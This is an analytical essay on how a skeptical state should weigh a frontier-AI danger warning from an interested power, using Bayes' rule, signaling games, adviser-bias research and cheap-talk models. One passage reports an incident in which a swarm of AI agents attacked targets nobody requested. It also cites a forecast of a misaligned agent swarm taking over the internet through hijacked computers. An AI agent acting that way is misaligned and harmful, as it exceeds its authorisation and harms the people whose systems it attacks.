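# Costly Signals and Bayesian Updating: How a Skeptical State Should Weigh AI Danger Warnings from an Interested Power

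## Why a warning from an interested state is hard to weigh

Governments and companies sometimes warn that a technology is dangerous and ask others to hold back from it. The warning is hard to weigh when the party issuing it leads in that technology, because it would gain from its rivals' restraint whether or not the danger is real. Game theorists call the party that issues a message the sender and the party that decides whether to believe it the receiver. An interested sender is one that gains from being believed, whether or not its message is true. A receiver that believes every such warning makes it easy for its rival to stay ahead, but ignoring them all would discard information from the people who work with the most advanced systems and will probably see trouble first.

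In 2026 the problem arose over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, in which American companies lead. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of one of those companies, Anthropic, published a warning titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and his plan ended with global coordination that would include authoritarian governments. He added that a coordinated slowdown could happen without the developers losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering",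 according to an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should a message like this move a skeptic? Probability theory has a standard answer, Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 10% is 1 to 9. The receiver begins with a prior, its probability for the claim before the evidence comes in, and ends with a posterior, its probability afterwards:

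posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a state gives a 10% probability to the claim that unrestricted frontier AI will cause a catastrophe. It then hears a warning that it would have expected with probability 50% if the claim were true and 10% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9. The posterior is 5/14, or about 36%, which is a large increase but still leaves the state thinking the claim is more likely false than true.

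Silence would also have been evidence. On the same numbers, the probability of hearing no warning is 50% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false, a ratio of about 0.56, so silence would have lowered the receiver's probability from 10% to about 6%. If the sender warns in all circumstances, the ratio for its warning is 1, and the receiver should stay at 10%.

The likelihood ratio divides the probability that the sender would warn if the danger were real by the probability that it would warn if there were no danger. The sender's motive affects only the second probability. A party that gains from alarm is more likely to raise one when nothing is wrong, which can pull the ratio down toward 1. The warning would count as evidence of safety only if the ratio fell below 1, and an interest in being believed does not by itself make a sender more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there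 is.

### From the danger to the message

Three links connect a danger to a warning about it. The world produces evidence, the sender forms a belief from that evidence, and the sender sends a message based on that belief. In Amodei's case, the evidence includes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. His belief is that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers within six to twelve months. The message is his essay, including its requests.

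Lawyers face the same problem with hearsay, where a witness repeats what someone else said outside court. Temple Law School describes a diagram by the legal scholar Laurence Tribe that sorts the ways such a statement can go wrong. The original speaker may have been ambiguous or insincere, or may have misperceived or misremembered the event. Ambiguity matters for AI warnings because "AI is dangerous" combines several claims. Amodei names loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, and a receiver could reasonably hold a different prior for each.

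Leaving ambiguous warnings aside, a false warning comes from a sender that is either mistaken or insincere. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which. People still argue over how much of the false American case about Iraqi weapons in 2003 was error and how much was salesmanship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sender concludes there is a danger 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there is none. If it reports its beliefs honestly, its warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. If it also warns half the time when it sees no danger, it warns in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and 60% of the cases where it is not, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

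| Sender | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible, honest | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Fallible, bluffs half the time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Perfect judge, bluffs half the time | 100% | 50% | 2 | 18% |

Bluffing weakens the warning here more than the sender's errors of judgment do. But even if the sender stopped bluffing, its warning would raise the receiver's probability of danger only to 31%, because an honest warning can't be better evidence than the belief behind it. If the sender had perfect judgment but kept bluffing, the probability would be lower still.

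Insincerity and error call for different remedies. To guard against insincerity, the receiver can look for acts that a bluffer would be unwilling to copy. A company that shut down its own most profitable model would give strong evidence that its leaders were frightened, but the shutdown would support their warning only as far as their fear is itself evidence of danger. To guard against error, the receiver needs to examine the underlying evidence directly or ask experts who reached their view independently. The sender's honesty also matters much less when the receiver can check the evidence for itself.

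### Types, separating and pooling

The rate of bluffing in the table was an assumption, but a real sender chooses how often to bluff based on how it expects the receiver to respond. Game theorists study this in signaling games, where each sender has a type. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, describes a state's type as its set of unobserved characteristics. For a danger warning, the type is mainly whether the sender believes what it is saying. The sender knows its type and picks a message or an act. The receiver sees only that choice, considers how likely each type was to make it, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and responds. The game is in equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior and the receiver's beliefs match how the types actually behave.

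In a separating equilibrium, sincere and insincere senders act differently, so the receiver can tell which type it faces. A long warranty can work this way because it costs the maker of a bad product far more than the maker of a good one. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike, and the receiver learns nothing about the sender's type. In between, the insincere type imitates the sincere one some of the time, like the bluffers in the table.

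Statements that carry no penalty for being false tend toward pooling, meaning that senders say the same thing whatever they privately know. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his model, one state decides how much to take from another without knowing how willing the other is to fight. The threatened state can first announce what it would fight for. If the aggressor took less after a fierce announcement, the threatened state would make one however weak its resolve. The aggressor therefore makes the same demand whatever it hears. The same reasoning applies to a state that leads in AI and mostly wants its rivals to slow down. If a warning reliably slowed them, the leader would issue one whether or not there was a danger, and the rivals could learn nothing from it. The parallel is imperfect because a catastrophe would hurt both sides,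 which gives a frightened sender some reason to want the receiver well informed.

Patell and Guest point out that the standard formal solutions hold a sender's type fixed, but a state's type can change because governments change their personnel and officials change their minds. A receiver that correctly judges one American administration to be sincere therefore learns little about the next one.

A receiver may also be unsure who the sender is. Chinese military researchers, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote, treated the abilities of the company Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power. A receiver that thinks this way got a confusing message in September 2026. Four days before Amodei's essay, according to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The day after the essay,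 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". To this receiver, the United States was warning of a danger while racing toward it. Even if the receiver treats the speakers as separate senders, Bessent's remark is only weak evidence against the danger, because he cited Chinese behavior and not the safety of AI.

### Is the danger real, and who is to hold back?

Even if the receiver decides that Amodei is sincere, it has to ask whether the danger is real and whether the sender wants limits on everyone or only on its rivals. Any combination of answers is possible. A skeptical state is in an awkward position if the danger is real but the sender wants only its rivals to stop.

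Anthropic had documented its interest four months before the essay. *2028* (2026), its policy paper on competition with China, recommended tighter controls on chips and action against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the paper, these measures together might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over Chinese developers. The paper also supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and held that such talks go best when the United States has a large advantage.

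The paper also argues that the lead itself serves safety, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models without prudent precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Someone who holds this view and sincerely fears AI will strongly want early limits on rivals, and so will someone who cares only about American dominance. The demand for chip controls therefore does little to distinguish between these two motives, and it is poor evidence for or against the danger.

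The sender's interest affects what the receiver could expect from an agreement. In an Associated Press story run by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the computing power that frontier AI requires.

None of this makes the danger less real. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is critical of self-regulation by AI companies and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He also accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine. Both can be true, because a share sale affects how readily a company would talk about what AI agents can do but has no effect on what they can do.

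### When restraint is worth its cost

A receiver does not need to be convinced before it acts. Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for precautions, and it applies here. Let restraint cost C, and let L be the loss that it averts if the danger is real. A state that does not restrain itself faces an expected loss of p × L, where p is its probability for the danger. Restraint is worth its cost when

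p > C ÷ L

With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5%. A state with a prior of 10% should already be holding back, with or without a warning. A strong enough warning could change the decision of a state with a prior of 2%. The prior odds are 1 to 49 and the threshold odds are 1 to 19, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 49/19, or about 2.6. A warning from the honest, fallible sender in the table would raise this state's estimate to 7.5%, which is above the threshold, while one from the fallible bluffer would raise it only to 3%.

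The sender's aims still matter because they affect C and L. L covers only the loss that the receiver's own restraint averts. That may be small if the leader keeps building, since a catastrophe that began in an American laboratory would not stop at the border. One-sided limits also raise C, because the receiver falls behind. If universal limits mean C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5%. One-sided limits might mean C = 4 and L = 5, which raises the threshold to 80%, so a state could believe quite firmly in the danger and still refuse to limit itself.

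Even limits that bind everyone hurt a weaker state more, because they may lock in its lower rank, so its C has to include the risk of permanent second-class status. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds into better algorithms and then a durable lead. Some writers go further and expect a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to prevail across all levers of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, but a rival that believes in it still has a reason to keep developing AI. If the fear raises C from 1 to 4 while L stays at 20, the threshold becomes 20%, and the state with a 2% prior needs a likelihood ratio above 12.

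Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive a similar asymmetry from a model in which two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. Let K be the cost of that catastrophe, measured against the benefit of winning safely. If its rival is pausing, a state should pause too when

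K ≥ (W ÷ (1 − s)) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × q − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1; s is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85; B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s) divided by the uncertainty about the technology; and q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. Only q differs between the leader and the laggard. The leader gains little by racing because it would probably win anyway, whereas the laggard would probably lose if both paused and so has more to gain. With W = 1, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a lead that gives the leader a 73% chance of winning, the leader should join a mutual pause once K passes about 0.4, while the laggard should race until K reaches about 2.8. Between those values, a mutual pause suits the leader but the laggard would break it, although both consider a catastrophe equally bad.

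The size of the lead also matters in practical proposals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next. It also assumes that signatories already consider the risk from AI comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s, which a skeptical state does not yet believe. The model of Roussel and colleagues does not cover a skeptical state either, since they give both players the same cost of catastrophe and leave disagreement about that cost to future work.

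## How much to discount a biased source

A receiver seldom knows whether it is dealing with an honest sender or a bluffer, so it has to settle on a likelihood ratio while it is still unsure. A simple rule does this. Let r be the probability that a source reports what it sees. A source that does so warns with probability h when the danger is real (its hit rate) and with probability f when there is no danger (its false alarm rate). With probability 1 − r, the source ignores the evidence and warns with probability q whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio of its warning is

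(r × h + (1 − r) × q) ÷ (r × f + (1 − r) × q)

The term (1 − r) × q is in both the numerator and the denominator because a source that ignores the evidence warns as often in a safe world as in a dangerous one. The larger this term is, the closer the ratio is to 1.

Suppose the receiver's prior is 10%, h is 0.9 and f is 0.1. If the receiver were certain that the source was honest, a warning would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and would raise the receiver's probability of danger to 50%. Now suppose the receiver thinks there is a 50% chance that the source is honest, so r is 0.5. If the source is eager to warn, with q at 0.9, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and the posterior is 17%. If the source is reluctant to warn, with q at 0.1, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5, and the posterior is 36%. The receiver starts with equal trust in both sources' honesty and judgment, so the gap comes entirely from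 how likely each is to warn when it is not reporting honestly.

| Chance of warning whatever the truth (q) | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Danger, after a warning | Danger, after no warning | Source honest, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (eager) | 1.8 | 17% | 2% | 17% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 21% | 5% | 26% |
| 10% (reluctant) | 5 | 36% | 6% | 64% |
| 0% | 9 | 50% | 6% | 100% |

When an eager source warns about one technology but not another, its silence about the second is stronger evidence than its warning about the first. Such a source stays quiet in 10% of dangerous cases and 50% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.2. Its silence therefore cuts the receiver's probability of danger from 10% to about 2%.

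An eager source's warning can count as much as a reluctant source's, but only if the receiver trusts the eager source much more. A warning from the reluctant source has a likelihood ratio of 5 when the receiver is 50% sure that the source is honest. For the eager source's warning to have the same ratio, the receiver would have to be 90% sure that the source was honest.

An interest can also bias a source's judgment without making the source dishonest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, cites research suggesting that biased advice is more often unconscious than deliberate. In the rule, unconscious bias raises f but doesn't change r. If f rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a warning from a source that is certainly honest has a ratio of 3 instead of 9. Similarly, an AI company that mostly attracts people who already fear AI could have a high false alarm rate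 even if everyone there is sincere.

### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker if it is believed. American courts admit some hearsay of this kind when the speaker is unavailable to testify, on the theory that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. In the rule, such a statement has a q close to zero. When q is exactly zero, the ratio is h ÷ f, which is 9 here, for any r above zero. The receiver no longer needs to trust the source much, because a dishonest source would not have said this. The receiver still has to allow for error, since a source can sincerely believe a damaging claim that is false.

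A stock analyst, for example, has reasons to praise a company if the analyst's bank has helped it sell shares or bonds. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, counted about 11,000 recommendations from such affiliated analysts in the decade to 2002, and fewer than 250 were to sell. A shareholder should take these rare "sell" ratings more seriously than the same rating from an unaffiliated analyst. Individual investors did react far more strongly to a "strong sell" from an affiliated analyst, but there were only 27 of these, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar consider the result hard to interpret.

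It is often unclear whether a statement is against the sender's interest. An AI company that calls its own product dangerous may frighten customers and invite regulation, but it may also slow its competitors and advertise how powerful the product is. The value of q depends on the net effect as the sender sees it. Amodei's call for the industry to slow down looks expensive for Anthropic, but he also wrote that developers could coordinate a slowdown without losing their commercial advantage. If he believes that, the call is less against Anthropic's interest than it seems.

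### Why a leader might prefer a biased adviser

Randall Calvert showed in the *Journal of Politics* in 1985 that a rational decision maker with imperfect advisers should, under reasonable conditions, sometimes seek out advice that leans toward what it already believes. This is because advice is useful only if it could change a decision. The result holds even if biased advice is no cheaper than neutral advice and has no value of its own.

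Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader wants to press ahead with an AI program, puts the probability of danger at 10% and would stop only if it rose above 40%. An even-handed adviser warns in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. A warning from this adviser raises the leader's estimate to 31%, so the program goes ahead whatever the adviser says. An enthusiast for the program might warn in only 50% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. The enthusiast misses more dangers, but a warning has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the estimate to 53%, which is enough to stop the program. A warning from an alarmist, who warns in 95% of dangerous cases and 50% of safe ones, would raise it only to 17%.

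Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation alerts a leader to a policy's potential harm in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. For a skeptical state that wants to build frontier AI, the most valuable warnings would therefore come from people who share its enthusiasm, including its own developers. Amodei's warning is less valuable to Beijing in this way because he would gain from Chinese restraint.

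There is a limit to how much bias a leader should tolerate. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser who shares the leader's politics but knows less, a better-informed adviser who is more biased, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the like-minded adviser, because doing so helps keep the informed one truthful. If the bias keeps growing, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser. Advisers in this model choose what to say based on how the leader will respond, whereas the discounting rule takes q as given.

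### What the warning reveals about its source

A warning changes the receiver's opinion of both the danger and the source. The last column of the table shows the change for the source, which is easier to follow with counts. Suppose a source could warn on 1,000 occasions. The danger is real on 100 of them, and the source is honest half the time.

- When it is honest, it gives 45 correct warnings and 45 false alarms.
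- When it ignores the evidence and is eager to warn, it gives 45 warnings that happen to be right and 405 that are wrong.

Of the 540 warnings, 90 come from an honest source, so the receiver should lower its probability that the source is honest from 50% to about 17%. The danger is also real in 90 of the 540 cases, so its probability happens to be the same. A warning from the reluctant source raises the probability of honesty from 50% to 64%.

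A warning raises the receiver's trust in a source only when an honest source would have been more likely to issue it than one that ignores the evidence. If the source that ignores the evidence warns 90% of the time, a warning can never raise trust. A receiver who puts the probability of danger at 10% expects an honest source to warn only 18% of the time, and even a receiver already certain of the danger expects it to warn no more than 90% of the time.

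The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed a well-known model of this kind. Their reliable source always reports the truth, so h is 1 and f is 0. Their unreliable source reports at random, in the simplest case as if by tossing a coin. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that, under this model, the receiver should trust a source less after it makes a claim the receiver thought improbable, and more after it makes one the receiver expected.

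Two reasonable receivers who at first disagree only about the danger can come to disagree about the source too. They apply the same ratio to its first warning, which moves both in the same direction, but the warning also changes how much each trusts the source. Suppose that q is 0.5 and that both start with a 50% probability that the source is honest. The source warns that AI could escape human control, which the skeptic thought 10% likely and the believer 90% likely. The skeptic's probability that the source is honest falls to 26%, while the believer's rises to 62%. The source then warns that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, which both had thought 50% likely. The skeptic now thinks this 61% likely and the believer 75%.

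Receivers can even move in opposite directions if they think the source may be systematically wrong. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model allows for such a source, which Collins and colleagues call "anti-reliable". A receiver should take its claims as evidence of the opposite. Suppose the receivers think the source is equally likely to be honest or to be a contrarian that warns in 10% of dangerous cases and 90% of safe ones. After the first warning, the skeptic thinks there is an 18% chance that the source is honest, and the believer thinks there is an 82% chance. After the second, the skeptic's probability for the biological danger falls from 50% to 24% and the believer's rises to 76%, although both have followed Bayes' rule. Collins and colleagues report that simulated groups of agents based on Olsson and Angere's model typically polarize. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both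 Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes a similar effect in elections, where negative information about a candidate can strengthen a rational voter's good opinion of that candidate.

A sender that wants to persuade skeptics therefore does better to start with the claim they find easiest to accept. If it starts with the most frightening one, they may discount everything that follows.

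Experiments suggest that people revise their view of a claim based on who made it, and their view of the speaker based on the claim. In one experiment by Collins and colleagues, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was on a scale from 0 to 10, learned who had made it and rated it again. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average. Unreliable speakers lowered them by 0.72, although in the Bovens and Hartmann model they should have had no effect. In a companion experiment, 131 people rated the speaker's reliability instead. An expected claim raised the rating by 0.45 points and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12.

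When Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments with new participants, three of the four effects appeared again. The fourth, the loss of trust after an unexpected claim, shrank to 0.2 points and could have been zero. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, however, found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their trust after a source backs an unlikely claim. But short stories about coughs and nurses differ greatly from arms control, and a drug addict has no obvious motive for recommending valium to someone else as a cough remedy.

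### Does motive matter to truth?

A receiver that cannot observe the danger needs to consider the source of a warning, because the warning's value as evidence depends on how often the sender would give it if there were no danger. This holds even though a claim is true or false whoever makes it, and even though textbooks on critical thinking have long listed attacks on the speaker among the fallacies. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, note that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments do not address the reliability of the source, and they use Bayesian methods to account for it.

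The case for discounting a biased source is weaker when the receiver can evaluate the source's argument for itself. If a company publishes the complete records of an incident and a foreign laboratory can reproduce it, the company's motives hardly matter. If the company says only that it has seen alarming things in private, the receiver must judge the claim mostly by the company's reliability. Most warnings combine evidence the receiver can check with claims it has to take on trust, and the discount should apply only to those claims.

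Some receivers make the opposite mistake and treat a known bias as disproof. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (Malhotra and Ginges, 2010) quotes the American congressman Floyd Spence on a treaty to limit nuclear weapons. He reasoned that the Russians would accept a treaty only if it was in their interest, and in that case "it cannot be in our best interest." That would follow if every Russian gain were an American loss, but both countries stood to gain from avoiding a nuclear war.

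The discounting rule shows why bias alone can't turn a warning into evidence of safety. The amount by which the ratio exceeds 1 is

r × (h − f) ÷ (r × f + (1 − r) × q)

The likelihood ratio is above 1 as long as there is some chance that the source is honest and an honest source warns more often when the danger is real. An extremely eager and untrustworthy source lowers the ratio to 1, but not below it. With r at 0.2 and q at 0.9, the ratio is about 1.2, which raises a prior of 10% to 12%.

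A source's claim can sometimes be evidence for its opposite. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another. The dealer may be recommending whichever car is worse in order to get rid of it. An AI company could behave similarly if it hid real dangers to avoid regulation and invented false ones to slow its rivals. This would require two motives, and evidence that the company wants to slow its rivals supports only the second.

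### How investors discount analysts

Stock recommendations are a good test of how well people discount in practice, because the bias is large and researchers can observe how investors trade. Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared analysts' recommendations, fewer than 5% of which were to sell, with trading on the New York Stock Exchange. They attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions such as pension funds. For each group, they measured whether buyers or sellers were unusually active on the day of a recommendation and the day after.

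| Recommendation by an unaffiliated analyst | Institutions | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No unusual trading | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No unusual trading |
| Sell | Sold | Sold |

Institutional investors read every positive or neutral recommendation as one step lower than stated, while individual investors took it literally. When the analyst was affiliated, institutions discounted positive recommendations further and no longer bought even after a "strong buy", but individuals didn't distinguish between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Over one year, a portfolio that followed affiliated analysts literally trailed the market by 17.8%, compared with 4.5% for one that followed unaffiliated analysts.

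Malmendier and Shanthikumar accept that the problem was partly that individuals did not know which analysts were affiliated. But that does not explain why individuals failed to adjust for the general shortage of "sell" ratings, which anyone following the recommendations could have noticed. Trade size is only a rough guide to who made the trade, though the results held with different size cutoffs.

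Governments and pension funds both have professional analysts. But a pension fund can learn how much to discount recommendations because it sees thousands of them, soon finds out how they turned out, and loses clients if it handles them badly. A state weighing a warning about an unprecedented catastrophe has no such record to learn from.

### When everyone knows about the conflict of interest

Anthropic has said publicly that it wants to preserve an American lead, so its conflict of interest is already disclosed. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used jars of coins to test whether people can correct for a conflict of interest they know about, and the dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 participants, all students, acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators read an adviser's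 suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and made their own estimate. They earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and for half of this second group, the estimator saw a disclosure of that incentive in large bold type.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
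|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers inflated their suggestions more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than they did without disclosure (a difference that was not statistically significant), but the advice had gone up by $4. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. They returned to both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

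Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin-jar study. People tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, and the errors grew partly because individual estimates were so scattered. A second study with 261 people used local houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000, which participants could judge better. Advisers with an incentive to inflate prices suggested an average of $236,137 when estimators did not know about the incentive and $255,394 when they did. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000.

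Later experiments have had conflicting results on whether disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that the encouraging results often come from laboratory settings that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

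Specific numbers are particularly hard to discount. In an experiment that Cain ran with Don Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students were told that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, some that it came from someone trying to push it down, and some that it was random. The students' answers moved strongly toward the suggestions, and what they were told about the source made no significant difference. Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months could influence officials who distrust him in the same way, unless they write down their own estimate before they read his.

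### Proposals from an adversary

People discount too little in these experiments, but they may discount too much when the source is an enemy. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. In an early experiment, Constance Stillinger and her co-authors asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts to both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% of respondents thought it favored the United States or was even-handed. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

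*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same pattern with real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated their own government's plan less favorably when they thought it was Palestinian. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. The effect also appeared within one country, as Jewish "hawks", but not "doves", thought a proposal attributed to a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people.

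Some of this devaluation may be reasonable. The effects of a peace plan's terms are hard to foresee, and Malhotra and Ginges point out that an opponent's support may be a sign that the plan mainly benefits the opponent. But they add that earlier research found devaluation even when a proposal had little ambiguity.

Malhotra and Ginges's own results suggest that an adversary's approval does not always count against a plan. In 2006, their interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, an unofficial plan for a two-state solution, and asked them to imagine the results of recent opinion polls. When the imagined poll showed that most Palestinians supported the plan, 48% of respondents said they would vote for it. When the poll showed that most Palestinians opposed the plan, 52% said they would, and the difference was not statistically significant. The opinion of other Israelis had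 a larger effect, with 57% in favor when most Israelis supported the plan and 39% when most opposed it. This is a weak test of reactive devaluation, because the study varied who liked the plan and not who wrote it, and the imagined polls only slightly changed what respondents believed about Palestinian opinion.

A source's bias is a weaker reason to discount its warnings than to discount its proposals. The same treaty can be good for one country and bad for another, but whether AI agents can escape human control has the same answer for both. A Chinese official has good reason to discount Amodei's chip proposals heavily because of who made them, and could easily discount his warning just as much without noticing.

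## What unbacked statements can convey

The discounting rule assumes that a dishonest source issues warnings at a fixed rate, but a real sender adjusts its words to its audience. If Beijing took a third off every American estimate of the danger from AI, Washington could add half to each one, and Beijing would arrive at the figure Washington wanted. This problem is worst with cheap talk, meaning statements that a sender can make without giving anything up, that bind no one and that cannot be checked.

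Whether cheap talk conveys anything depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which one side's gain is always exactly the other's loss and the receiver might as well ignore every message. Fearon's threatened state was in a similar position, because it wanted the aggressor to take less regardless of its own resolve. A state that leads in AI, by contrast, may want its rivals to take the danger a little more seriously than the facts justify, but not to become so frightened that they sabotage American data centers.

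### Crawford and Sobel's model

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a sender can convey when interests overlap only partly. In the standard example, the danger t lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The sender knows t and sends a message. The receiver then chooses a response a, such as how strictly to limit its own AI development. Their losses are

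receiver's loss = (a − t)²

sender's loss = (a − t − b)²

The receiver wants its response to match the danger, while the sender wants the response to be higher by b. Both sides know b.

Suppose b is 0.1 and the receiver at first believes exact figures. When the danger is 0.5, the sender wants a response of 0.6, so it reports 0.6. A receiver that expects this subtracts 0.1, so the sender reports 0.7 instead. Each further correction leads to a further exaggeration, so exact figures can't stay believable.

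Two rough grades can. Suppose the sender says "low" when the danger is below some cut x and "high" when it is above.

1. A receiver that hears "low" knows only that the danger is between 0 and x, so it responds with the midpoint, x/2. If it hears "high", it responds with (1 + x)/2.
2. When the danger is exactly x, the sender must be indifferent between the two words, or it would switch words for dangers close to the cut. The response it wants, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses it can get, so x + b = x/2 + 1/4.
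3. Solving for x gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b at 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the receiver responds with 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". A sender that sees a danger of 0.25 would like a response of 0.35. It truthfully says "low", since 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is. Having only two messages keeps the sender honest here, because it can exaggerate only by saying "high", which would raise the response too far.

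A third grade would not be possible. The indifference condition makes each range 4b wider than the one below it, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which add up to more than 1. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the general rule that N grades are possible only if 2 × N × (N − 1) × b is less than 1. Two grades need b below 0.25. At 0.25 or above, the cut falls to zero or lower, so the sender would say "high" whatever it saw and the receiver would learn nothing.

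| Bias (b) | Ranges the sender can distinguish | Receiver's responses | Chance that danger exceeds 0.5, after the highest grade | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 94% | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.15, 0.65 | 71% | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 0.05, 0.55 | 56% | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 0–1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.083 |

A biased sender can convey only coarse grades of danger with words alone. Even a bias of 0.01 allows only seven grades. Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months is more precise than an interested sender can make credible this way. A skeptic that thinks him moderately biased should take the forecast to mean only something like "high danger", unless it can check the reasoning behind it.

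The grades also differ in how much they move the receiver. When b is 0.2, "high" covers nine-tenths of the scale and raises the receiver's response only from 0.5 to 0.55, while "low" reduces it to 0.05. Reassurance from a sender that wants alarm is informative for the same reason that a statement against interest is.

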